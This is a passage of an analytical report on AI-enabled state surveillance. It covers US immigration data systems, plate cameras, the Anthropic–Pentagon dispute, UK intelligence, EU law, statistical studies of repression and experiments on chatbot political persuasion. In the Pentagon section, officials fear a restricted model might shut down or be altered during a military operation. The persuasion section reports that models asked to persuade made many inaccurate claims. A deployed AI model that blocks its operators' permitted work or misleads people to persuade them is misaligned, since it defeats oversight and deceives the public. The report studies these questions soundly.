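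These records show an agency linking data to find one group, immigrants it believes it can deport. They contain nothing like the Xinjiang platform's 36 types of suspicious person. But a system that can find any immigrant's current address can find anyone else's too, so policy and law, rather than technical limits, restrict its use to immigrants.

### AI and student visas

The US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme is a weaker example of AI surveillance than its reputation suggests. In March 2025 Axios reported that the department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Privacy International's study *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) describes the programme as part of a wider American move to collect and analyse more data for immigration policing.

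In July 2025, a Homeland Security official testified in a Boston court that a team had reviewed more than 5,000 people, most of whose names came from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. The team wrote reports on between 100 and 200 of them. Analysts could do this work with a web browser, without AI. AI may have played a larger part in other cases, but the public evidence for that comes mostly from what officials told reporters early on.

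The punishments are much better documented. Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, spent about six weeks in detention after she co-wrote an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza, until a federal judge ordered her release. In September 2025 another judge, William Young, ruled after the Boston trial that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over their political speech. So a democratic government searched for people's opinions and punished people for them, apparently without needing much AI.

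### Licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that photograph passing cars and let police search for a plate or a description. Police forces can share their cameras, so one officer can search a large part of the country. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that an officer in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and listed an abortion as the reason. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. The site also found more than 4,000 searches by local police for immigration purposes, some as favours to federal agents.

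Later that year the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests. The count is a poor guide to how often police track demonstrators, because the logs record only the label an officer typed. A search labelled "protest" could concern an assault, and a search about a protest could be labelled only "investigation".

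Outsiders know about these searches because the software prompts users to enter a reason and public-records laws let people request the logs. After these searches were exposed, Illinois officials found that federal border agents had gained access to the state's plate data in breach of state law, Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies, and several cities ended their contracts. Because the network belongs to thousands of local bodies, voters can shrink it more easily than they could a national system.

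### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The gap in the law on purchased data mattered in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

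The Pentagon and Amodei both said they opposed illegal surveillance. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and noted that this was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Amodei replied, in effect, that some of it was legal, because the government could buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. A contract for "all lawful uses" would therefore rule out illegal surveillance but still allow surveillance using purchased records, which was Amodei's concern.

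The department also objected on practical grounds. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said no supplier could have a veto over the military, and Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, claimed that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation.

Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the military has a copy of Claude, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what anyone types into it. That is a good answer to the fear of sabotage, but it also means the limits on how Claude is used exist only in the contract. They protect the public less than they seem to, because Anthropic might never find out if an agency quietly broke the rule on surveillance.

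On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the risk designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

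Hegseth used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Main reasoning | The government unlawfully punished a critic | The Pentagon could reasonably see the restrictions as a risk |
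| Latest position | Still in effect on 25 September | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin thought the government's own conduct undermined its claim that Anthropic was a threat. Only days before calling the company one, Hegseth had been prepared to treat Claude as essential to national security. The day after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

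The Washington court gave the Pentagon's judgment more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The restrictions were not secret, and the Pentagon could have bought a different model.

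The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the Washington case as ongoing in November 2026. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear the case because that court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

The Pentagon's supporters have a serious point about who should decide. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. However, the argument is strongest if the law already forbids the abuses people fear, and the law on purchased data does not.

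A complete victory for Anthropic would not change that law. Lin said the department was free to choose another supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never raised such concerns. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomes the ruling on behalf of EFF but notes that it left open whether a company's choices about how people use its technology are protected speech. The case is mostly about whether the government can punish a company for criticising it. Neither court was considering whether the government can use AI to analyse purchased records of Americans' lives.

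### Is technology still the limit?

The journalist James Ball worked on the *Guardian*'s coverage of Edward Snowden's NSA leaks. Ball (2026) argues in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that pervasive surveillance is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". He imagines an American city preparing to protest against immigration raids. In his scenario, federal agencies use purchased data to match anonymous accounts to real people, while hundreds of AI personas talk their way into private chat groups. By the time the march begins, facial recognition systems are ready to identify the organisers, and mass arrests follow.

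Ball's best evidence is a comparison with the NSA of a decade ago. The agency collected far more than it could analyse, and when it had to justify a programme that had cost billions of dollars, it could point to only one donation of $8,500 to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Language models remove much of that limit on analysis. Estimates of what it would cost to read a whole country's messages support his argument, and commercial data brokers have also made collection cheaper.

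The word "alone" is too strong. Ball presents the scene as a hypothetical, and no public record shows the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that stay trusted for months. Each tool exists in some form, but using them all together compounds their errors. If four steps each work 80 percent of the time, all four work for only 41 percent of targets. Ball also concedes that an administration would face court challenges it might lose, so judges are a limit separate from policy and budgets.

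Courts and legislators have sometimes imposed such limits. In 2015, two years after Snowden's leaks, a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's mass collection of phone records was illegal, and Congress ended it. Ball thinks the world was largely indifferent to the leaks, and he is probably right about the public. But ending the programme also depended on an insider willing to leak, and AI could reduce the number of such insiders in a future programme.

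Americans have been safer than people in Xinjiang mainly because an official with a bad list usually needs a judge's cooperation to keep someone locked up. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, gave Ball a different explanation, saying that people still have their liberal rights thanks to "the good fortune of incompetence". But crude software was enough to help send thousands of people to camps in a week in Xinjiang, which suggests that incompetence offers little protection.

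### What the police get from it

Governments want these tools for ordinary reasons, and some of the tools work. After a gunman killed two students at Brown University in December 2025, police used Flock's cameras to help trace his car. Flock says its products help solve about 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, but the company has an obvious interest in a high estimate. Independent research on older cameras has found more modest effects. A 2019 review of 40 years of studies by Piza and colleagues found that crime fell by about 13 percent where there was CCTV, with the clearest effects in car parks and no significant effect on violent crime.

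London's Metropolitan Police has published unusually detailed figures for live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025:

- Cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces.
- The system produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false.
- Police made 962 arrests.

The London system produced one false alert for every 315,000 faces. The strict setting in the earlier example of the calibration dilemma wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, so London's false alert rate was about 30 times lower. But the London system's task is much easier, because it checks whether a face matches a particular photograph, while a system for predicting dissent has to guess what someone will do. The figures also leave out wanted people whom the cameras missed. Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people, which is enough to justify looking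 for bias, though ten alerts are too few to measure it.

The police say they immediately delete the biometric data of anyone who does not match. If so, they keep no record of most people who walk past. Mobile Fortify's photographs, by contrast, stay on file for 15 years. Similar software can therefore be used to build very different systems. A short watchlist and quick deletion limit the data that a later, less scrupulous government would inherit.

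### Britain's intelligence agencies

The London figures are public because the police chose to publish them. Intelligence agencies rarely publish such information, so Privacy International, a campaign group in London, had to rely on leaked documents, procurement notices and cautious public statements for its November 2026 study. The group concluded that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of huge quantities of public and private data. The tools can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets.

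The heads of the CIA and MI6 said in 2024 that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find important information in large amounts of data. In 2025, the British government added £330 million over four years to a national security investment fund. Neither fact shows what the agencies do with any particular person's data, so the study's careful wording is justified. Its firmer finding is that British governments keep exempting intelligence agencies from legal rules that apply to everyone else.

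Privacy International concludes that the agencies operate with "few guardrails or consequences". That seems somewhat too strong for surveillance in general. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the agencies need warrants approved by a judicial commissioner to use their most intrusive powers. In 2023, in a case brought by Privacy International and another group, a tribunal ruled that the security service MI5 had unlawfully held people's data for years. The tribunal did hold MI5 to the law, but very late. The case also concerned how MI5 stored data, and a warrant to collect a dataset may do little to restrict what an AI system later infers from it.

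### What the law forbids

The European Union has the most specific rules. Its AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025, including some that come straight from the "1984 on steroids" scenario:

| | European Union | Britain | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Illegal if it causes unrelated or disproportionate harm | No specific ban | No specific ban |
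| Live facial recognition by police | Illegal, with exceptions | Legal under general laws and police policies | No specific statute |
| Buying people's location data | Data protection law restricts it | Data protection law restricts it, with security exemptions | Agencies buy it without a warrant |
| National security uses of AI | Outside the AI Act | Exempt from many rules | No general AI statute |

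The social scoring ban applies to companies as well as governments. It covers systems that score people over time on their behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to harsher treatment than their conduct deserves. Refusing someone a loan because a political post lowered their score would clearly be illegal. A scheme that only gave rewards might not be covered.

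The ban on live facial recognition has more exceptions. Where national law allows it, police can get permission from a judge or an independent authority to use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. In an emergency, they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser, so police who are barred from identifying marchers during a protest might still be able to identify them later.

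Hungary tested these limits almost at once when its parliament passed a law in March 2025 allowing police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Budapest's Pride march. Well over 100,000 people marched in June anyway, and the police announced that they would not punish those who attended. As with unveiled women in Tehran, there were too many people to punish. The EU's ban did not stop Hungary from passing the law, and the size of the crowd seems to have protected the marchers at least as well as the ban did.

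American law lets government agencies buy data that they would need a court order to demand. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required a court order for these purchases too. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Closing this gap would do more to limit AI surveillance of Americans than any company's terms of use, because it would apply to every supplier and every model.

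### When a tool becomes authoritarian

Privacy International's global report *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (October 2026) applies the word "authoritarian" to particular uses of technology rather than to whole countries. Its examples of authoritarian facial recognition come from Britain, Brazil, and Israel and the Palestinian territories. Its chapter on spyware covers US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) as well as the governments of Egypt and Saudi Arabia. This usage is a helpful reminder that elections don't make surveillance harmless, but it can hide an important difference between these countries in what people can do about surveillance once they discover it.

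Police in London and Moscow both use facial recognition on crowds, but people in Britain are better protected because courts there can make the police stop. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that police in South Wales had used it unlawfully, because their rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The police had to change the rules. Nikolay Glukhin, who carried a cardboard figure of a protester on the Moscow metro, won his case only at the European Court of Human Rights, whose authority Russia had already rejected.

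People also have to know about surveillance before they can challenge it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit against a secret surveillance programme because the journalists, lawyers and human rights groups who brought it couldn't prove that anyone had listened to them. Once disclosed, Flock's search logs gave campaigners evidence they could take to a city council, but the targets of a British intelligence model may never learn that it exists.

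In Poland, an election led to investigations of political surveillance. The government had used the spyware Pegasus, which takes over a target's phone, on opponents including Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign in 2019. After the governing party lost power following the October 2023 election, the next government opened investigations and disclosed that the state had used Pegasus on 578 people. But the governing party had won in 2019 while it could read its opponent's messages, so surveillance can damage the elections that are supposed to restrain it. A government that spies on judges, journalists or opposition politicians is therefore more dangerous to a democracy than one that monitors many more people to find stolen cars.

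Elections are least useful to noncitizens, the main targets of the American immigration systems. Öztürk could ask a judge to release her, but she could not vote against the officials who had detained her.

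## Statistical studies of whether surveillance keeps rulers in power

Statistical studies compare many towns, counties or countries to test whether surveillance helps rulers stay in power. Poland's governing party lost the 2023 election although the state had spied on its opponents, while China's Communist Party has built a vast surveillance system and is still in power. Neither case shows whether surveillance helped, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

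The obvious comparison gives the wrong answer, because rulers put surveillance where they already expect trouble, as in Dragu and Lupu's model of preventive repression. Here are two invented towns:

| | Protests a year without cameras | Do the police buy cameras? | Protests a researcher would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet town | 2 | No | 2 |
| Restless town | 10 | Yes | 7 |

The cameras prevented three protests, but the town with cameras still has more than three times as many as the other town. A careless researcher would conclude that cameras cause protests. Researchers can also overestimate how many protests cameras prevent, since a rich and well-run local government can afford more cameras and may face fewer protests anyway.

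Researchers can't assign police cameras at random, so they look for natural experiments, in which an accident of history or geography takes the place of random assignment.

### Police purchases after unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used the weather. They studied facial recognition in China's prefectures, which are administrative areas between a province and a county, and combined three kinds of records:

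- Unrest: 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports.
- Purchases: nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of them, police and other public security bodies bought from facial recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.
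- Suppliers: the software that 7,837 facial recognition companies registered with the government, and the companies' export deals.

They first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy more facial recognition technology. After a quarter with about 18 extra incidents of unrest (one standard deviation, a measure of how much the number typically varies), public security bodies in the prefecture signed about 0.7 more facial recognition contracts than usual, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest and jumped just after it, so the police were probably reacting to it.

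Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the police purchases. A local economic crisis, for example, might bring workers onto the streets and also change the police budget. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, but it is unlikely to affect how much software the police buy three months later in any other way. Beraja and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to choose, from 18 weather measures and their combinations, those that predicted when unrest would happen. If the police also buy more software after unrest that the weather made more likely, the unrest is probably the cause.

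They did buy more, and the estimated effect was nearly twice as large with this method, at about 1.3 extra contracts. The size of the effect is less reliable than its direction, because the method divides the data at random and the result varies with the division. Across 100 different divisions, the median effect was 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 in the main result and 0.20 without the weather.

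Weather alone did not predict unrest strongly, so the test's algorithm could also use whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. That makes sense, since people protest in good weather only if they have something to protest about. But unrest elsewhere isn't random in the way that weather is.

After unrest, the police also bought more high-resolution cameras. In the year after buying facial recognition, they hired fewer new officers and gave a larger share of them desk jobs. These figures suggest that the software replaced some patrols, unlike in Xinjiang, where mass surveillance came with an enormous recruitment drive.

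### Did facial recognition reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues compared how different prefectures responded to weather that favoured protest. They couldn't simply compare the number of incidents in places with and without surveillance technology, because the police buy it where unrest is likely.

In a prefecture with an average amount of police facial recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest added about 17 incidents per quarter. Where police had one standard deviation more of the technology, the same weather added about 13, so facial recognition reduced the weather's effect by roughly 25%. The reduction was more than 50% where the police had also bought cameras to go with the software, but cameras without the software had no measurable effect.

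Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and public banks, had no clear effect on unrest. This suggests that the result doesn't arise simply because governments that buy AI are better at governing. Past unrest didn't explain the result either, and allowing for police hiring hardly changed it.

This is good evidence, but for a narrower claim than "AI cuts unrest by a quarter". In average weather, the extra facial recognition reduced unrest by only about 0.15 incidents per quarter, from an average of 2.4, and even that could be due to chance once the calculation accounts for population. So the technology seems to remove some of the peaks in unrest and leave the ordinary level almost unchanged. That might be enough for a ruler, because in Kuran's model of revolutions the danger comes from the unusual day when a crowd grows large enough for everyone else to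 join.

Although the weather was random, the amount of facial recognition in each prefecture was not. If the police forces that bought the most software also recruited the most informers, the informers could have produced much the same data. Those forces might also have put more pressure on local journalists, and GDELT counts only events reported in the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left this kind of local unrest alone, and that protests, demands and threats all show similar patterns although some are more sensitive. This reduces the concern about censorship but doesn't address the possible effect of informers.

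Only about a quarter of the incidents counted as "unrest" were protests. The others were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, or threats, such as a threatened boycott.

The study measures local incidents in a country whose rulers were never close to losing power during those years, so it can't show that facial recognition kept the Communist Party in office. The researchers explicitly reject the idea that China's stability has so far depended mainly on AI.

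### What the suppliers gained

The second half of *AI-tocracy* examines whether repression benefits the AI industry. Beraja and colleagues followed companies before and after their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest. Two years after the contract, a typical company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of the additional products were for commercial customers, such as shops.

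Companies whose first contract came from a hospital or school in a place with as much unrest generally gained less. The likely reason is that a company working for the police can train its software on street video and identity records that it could never collect itself, then use what it learns in other products. Police suppliers were also about three times as likely to start exporting, though exporters remained rare. The team found no sign that rival companies suffered.

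Together, the two halves describe a loop in which unrest leads to police contracts, the contracts produce better AI, and better AI makes unrest easier to control. This matters for Caplan's argument that a totalitarian state must choose between keeping its future leaders loyal and keeping up with its rivals. If repression itself drives innovation, the state may not have to make that choice in at least one industry.

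It is unclear how far this extends beyond one industry. The study covers only facial recognition, so it can't show whether the money and engineers would have achieved more in medicine or chip design. It also counts products without measuring their quality. The team infers a political motive from the timing of the contracts, without direct evidence of why they were signed, and some of those police departments may only have wanted to fight ordinary crime.

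### Arrests in place of welfare

Better surveillance might also change how a ruler deals with people who are unhappy but not yet protesting. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) assumes that a dictator can buy support or punish opponents, and that punishing the right people requires more information than buying support does.

Suppose a county has 1,000 discontented people, ten of whom would organise a protest. Better welfare for everyone costs 1 per person, or 1,000 in total. It won't satisfy the ten, but it will satisfy enough of the others that the ten have nobody to lead. Arresting someone costs 20. If the police know who the ten are, arresting them costs only 200, but if they can only narrow the search to 100 suspects, arresting them all costs 2,000. The government will therefore pay for welfare until its list of suspects is shorter than 50 names. (The numbers are invented, but the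 reasoning is Xu's.)

He tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police data system that reached different counties at different times. The first phase linked population records to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, for instance, the local police got an alert. The second phase, from 2006, added street cameras.

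Xu compared the change in counties that had completed the system with the change in counties that had not. If arrests rise from two to five in the first group and from two to three in the second, the estimated effect of surveillance is two extra arrests. This method, which economists call "difference-in-differences", avoids the problem of the two invented towns because it compares a county that was always restless with its own past.

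Counties with the Golden Shield spent more on police, prosecutors and courts, and detained more political activists. They spent less on welfare and provided fewer other public goods. The central government paid for most of the system, so equipment costs alone don't explain the higher local security spending.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the system, which is doubtful for the first phase. Xu identified the early finishers from a list of about 40 prefectures that the Ministry of Public Security honoured for excellent work on the project. A police force that wins awards may well be more ambitious than its neighbours, and its budget might have grown faster anyway. Xu tried to correct for this by controlling for each county's earlier repression and by matching similar counties, and the results held.

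The second phase is a better test because the ministry spread 660 pilot counties and urban districts fairly evenly across the country, and earlier political arrests did not predict which ones it chose. The outcome is harder to measure, though. The study uses 4,531 detentions from 2006 to 2017, taken from a list that a US congressional commission compiled with the help of human rights groups. That is only about 1.5 per county, and the list omits unreported arrests.

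Xu's findings don't fit the gamified scenario very well. Better data let local governments spend less on keeping the public content, whereas in the scenario it lets the state reward people more cleverly. Xu also doubts that paying off individual opponents would work. Opponents could take the reward and protest later, the government could stop paying, and everyone who got nothing would resent it. A score that gives cheap privileges to people who are already loyal avoids some of these problems, but it does little about the ten organisers.

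### The lasting cost of informers

Surveillance may continue to harm people after the regime has gone. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, used East Germany as a natural experiment. The Stasi had many more informers per head in some counties than in others, partly because of how it organised its regional administration. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a regional border could therefore have similar people and economies but quite different numbers of informers.

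After reunification, people in counties with more informers trusted other people and institutions less. They also had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed and less likely to be self-employed. An earlier version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), found that these counties had fewer patents per person and larger population losses through the 1990s and 2000s. Distrust may help explain the economic effects, since it is hard to start a business if you are afraid to confide in a partner.

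The comparison assumes that nothing else important changed at the regional border. A hardline regional leadership might have both encouraged the Stasi to recruit more informers and managed the local economy badly, in which case damage caused by bad management would be wrongly attributed to the informers. The 2015 version partly addresses this with a second method that removes any fixed differences between counties, and it still found economic damage.

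It is less clear that AI surveillance would do the same harm. East Germans had reason to distrust their friends because any of them might be an informer, a risk that cameras don't create. Some of the lost trust may also date from after reunification, when people could read their own files and find out who had reported them. Surveillance by software might therefore do less harm than the Stasi did, but the gamified version, in which citizens police their friends' scores, could recreate the problem.

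This is compatible with the finding that surveillance helped Chinese AI companies. *AI-tocracy* measured the companies that sold the equipment, while the German study measured the places where people lived under surveillance. A government could easily end up with both a stronger software industry and a more suspicious, less enterprising population.

### Do digital dictatorships last longer?

None of these studies measures whether a regime survives, which requires comparing countries. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) makes this comparison for the world's dictatorships from 2001 to 2017, using an index of digital repression based on experts' ratings of each government.

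More digital repression was associated with fewer protests. When a government increased its digital repression by one point on the index, a little more than the typical variation, the chance of at least one protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58 percent, so most protests presumably still went ahead.

Surveillance was also associated with more torture and political killing. This counts against the hope that dictators with good surveillance software will no longer need violence. Frantz and colleagues think that surveillance helps governments find the people they want to hurt, which is consistent with Xu's results on arrests.

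The results on survival depend on the comparison. Among all dictatorships, those with one point more digital repression had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, from an average of about 3.8 percent. If those risks stayed constant, the difference would add up:

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% (the average) | 46% | 0.04% |
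| 2.5% (one point more digital repression) | 60% | 0.6% |

Even on this favourable estimate, a regime would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of lasting two centuries. For an even chance, its yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.35 percent, less than a tenth of the average. The data therefore do not support the idea that totalitarianism can be stable, though they predate the technology that is supposed to make it so.

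The estimate is also probably too favourable. Frantz and colleagues found that when the same regime increased its digital repression, the effect on its survival was close to zero and could have been due to chance. Even the difference between regimes was not statistically significant when they used more standard methods.

The estimated 1.3-point drop in the yearly risk of collapse also seems too large. Protests brought down 23 percent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, and preventing every one of those collapses would have lowered the average yearly risk by only about 0.9 points. Counting regimes that lost elections held amid protests would narrow the gap, but digital repression prevented only a small share of protests. The regimes that repress most online are probably sturdier for other reasons, such as a strong ruling party or oil money.

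But the study doesn't prove that digital repression is useless either. Only 41 regimes collapsed in the sample, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The index is also a poor measure of surveillance, because only one of its six parts covers monitoring, and only on social media. The others cover censorship, internet shutdowns, and state-controlled alternatives to foreign social networks, so a government can score highly just by switching off the internet, without monitoring anyone.

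The same three researchers made a bolder case in a magazine article. According to the extract in Democracy Digest, the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since, as digital tools have spread. The timing is suggestive, but many of the longest-lived regimes in their data are much older than the internet. China's dates from 1949, North Korea's from 1948 and Oman's monarchy from 1741. Military coups also became rarer, for reasons that may have little to do with digital tools.

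Yoo and Moon (2025) point out in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* that most authoritarian leaders fall to insiders, while research on digital repression has concentrated on the public. This is compatible with protests having become a leading cause of regime collapse, because a party or an army can replace a leader and keep the regime. But it means that a ruler who faces no protests could still be removed by insiders.

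### Who buys Chinese surveillance AI

If surveillance helps rulers, exports could spread the benefit to governments that can't build it themselves. The *AI-tocracy* team examined this in a later study. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and related systems between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, the average country bought this many:

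| Deals per importing country | From China | From the United States | From all exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

Democracies bought more than twice as much overall, perhaps because they are richer. But China's sales, unlike American sales, leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies. To check whether China simply sells more of everything to such countries, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and lasers. After allowing for that pattern, they found that autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than strong democracies to buy China's surveillance AI. The other products showed no such bias, and Chinese aid did not explain it.

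These governments, unlike strong democracies, were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. Police in Chinese prefectures followed the same pattern. The purchases coincided with other signs of decline, such as less fair elections.

The study doesn't show that Chinese cameras cause democracy to decline. A president who plans to rig the next election might buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year, and the elections would have become less fair even without the cameras. The data record deals but not how buyers used the equipment. They also come largely from company announcements, and American companies may be less willing than others to announce a sale to a dictator. The main comparisons between China and other exporters stayed much the same when the team left out American sales.

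### What language models could change

All of these data come from 2021 or earlier, before governments had language models that could interpret people's conversations, so the studies probably understate what a well-equipped government could do now. *AI-tocracy* found that facial recognition worked much better when the police also had good cameras. A model that analyzes messages might also make facial recognition more effective, though nobody has measured this.

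Xu's argument also implies a larger effect today. A government switches from welfare to arrests when its list of suspects becomes short enough, and language models might be good at shortening such lists. If so, many people who never considered protesting would lose services that the government no longer needed to provide.

Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue from Chinese evidence that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules, partly because they watch themselves and each other, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with. If so, a study covering only the first few years after cameras are installed would overstate the long-run effect. Frantz and colleagues found that, over time, digital repression became slightly worse at preventing protest altogether but better at reducing the number of protests.

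The first buyers may also have had the most to gain, because Chinese police bought facial recognition after unrest. The estimates therefore come largely from places that had unrest to prevent, and the same system would achieve less in a quiet town.

The largest gap in this research concerns threats from inside the regime. If AI helps a ruler find disloyal officials, as Nagawa argues, it might protect him from the people most likely to remove him. A study that counts street protests would miss this benefit. It would be hard to measure, because coups have become rare and a plot that surveillance stops early may never become public.

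## Experiments on AI persuasion and state propaganda

Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive chatbot, so the evidence on persuasion is less confounded than the evidence on surveillance, though it is also narrower. The scenario requires AI to change people's minds, keep them changed for years, and make people obey. Researchers have thoroughly tested single conversations, but the longest follow-up so far is about ten months, and the closest test of obedience has been asking people to sign petitions.

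### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults chatted online with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They first rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The model then argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and after about nine minutes participants rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

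The average conversation moved people 9.4 points further than the control group. The effect was 11.8 points for the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3. Stronger models have since replaced all three. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model.

Some changes made the models more persuasive than others:

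| Change | Extra effect |
|---|---|
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 points |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

The result in the last row counts against a scenario built on tailored propaganda. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In these experiments, the models had only a few facts about each person, such as age, party and reasons for an opinion. A government that had read someone's messages for ten years would know far more, and nobody has tested how much that would help.

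### Facts, true or not

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but claims became less accurate as the models made more of them. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

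A model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive than one they told to use facts. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A propagandist needs many claims, though, and will run out of true ones before false ones.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3 points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump one, and the effect for Donald Trump was about 2 points. In Canada and Poland the effects were between 6 and 10 points. In Canada, a chatbot arguing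 for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence.

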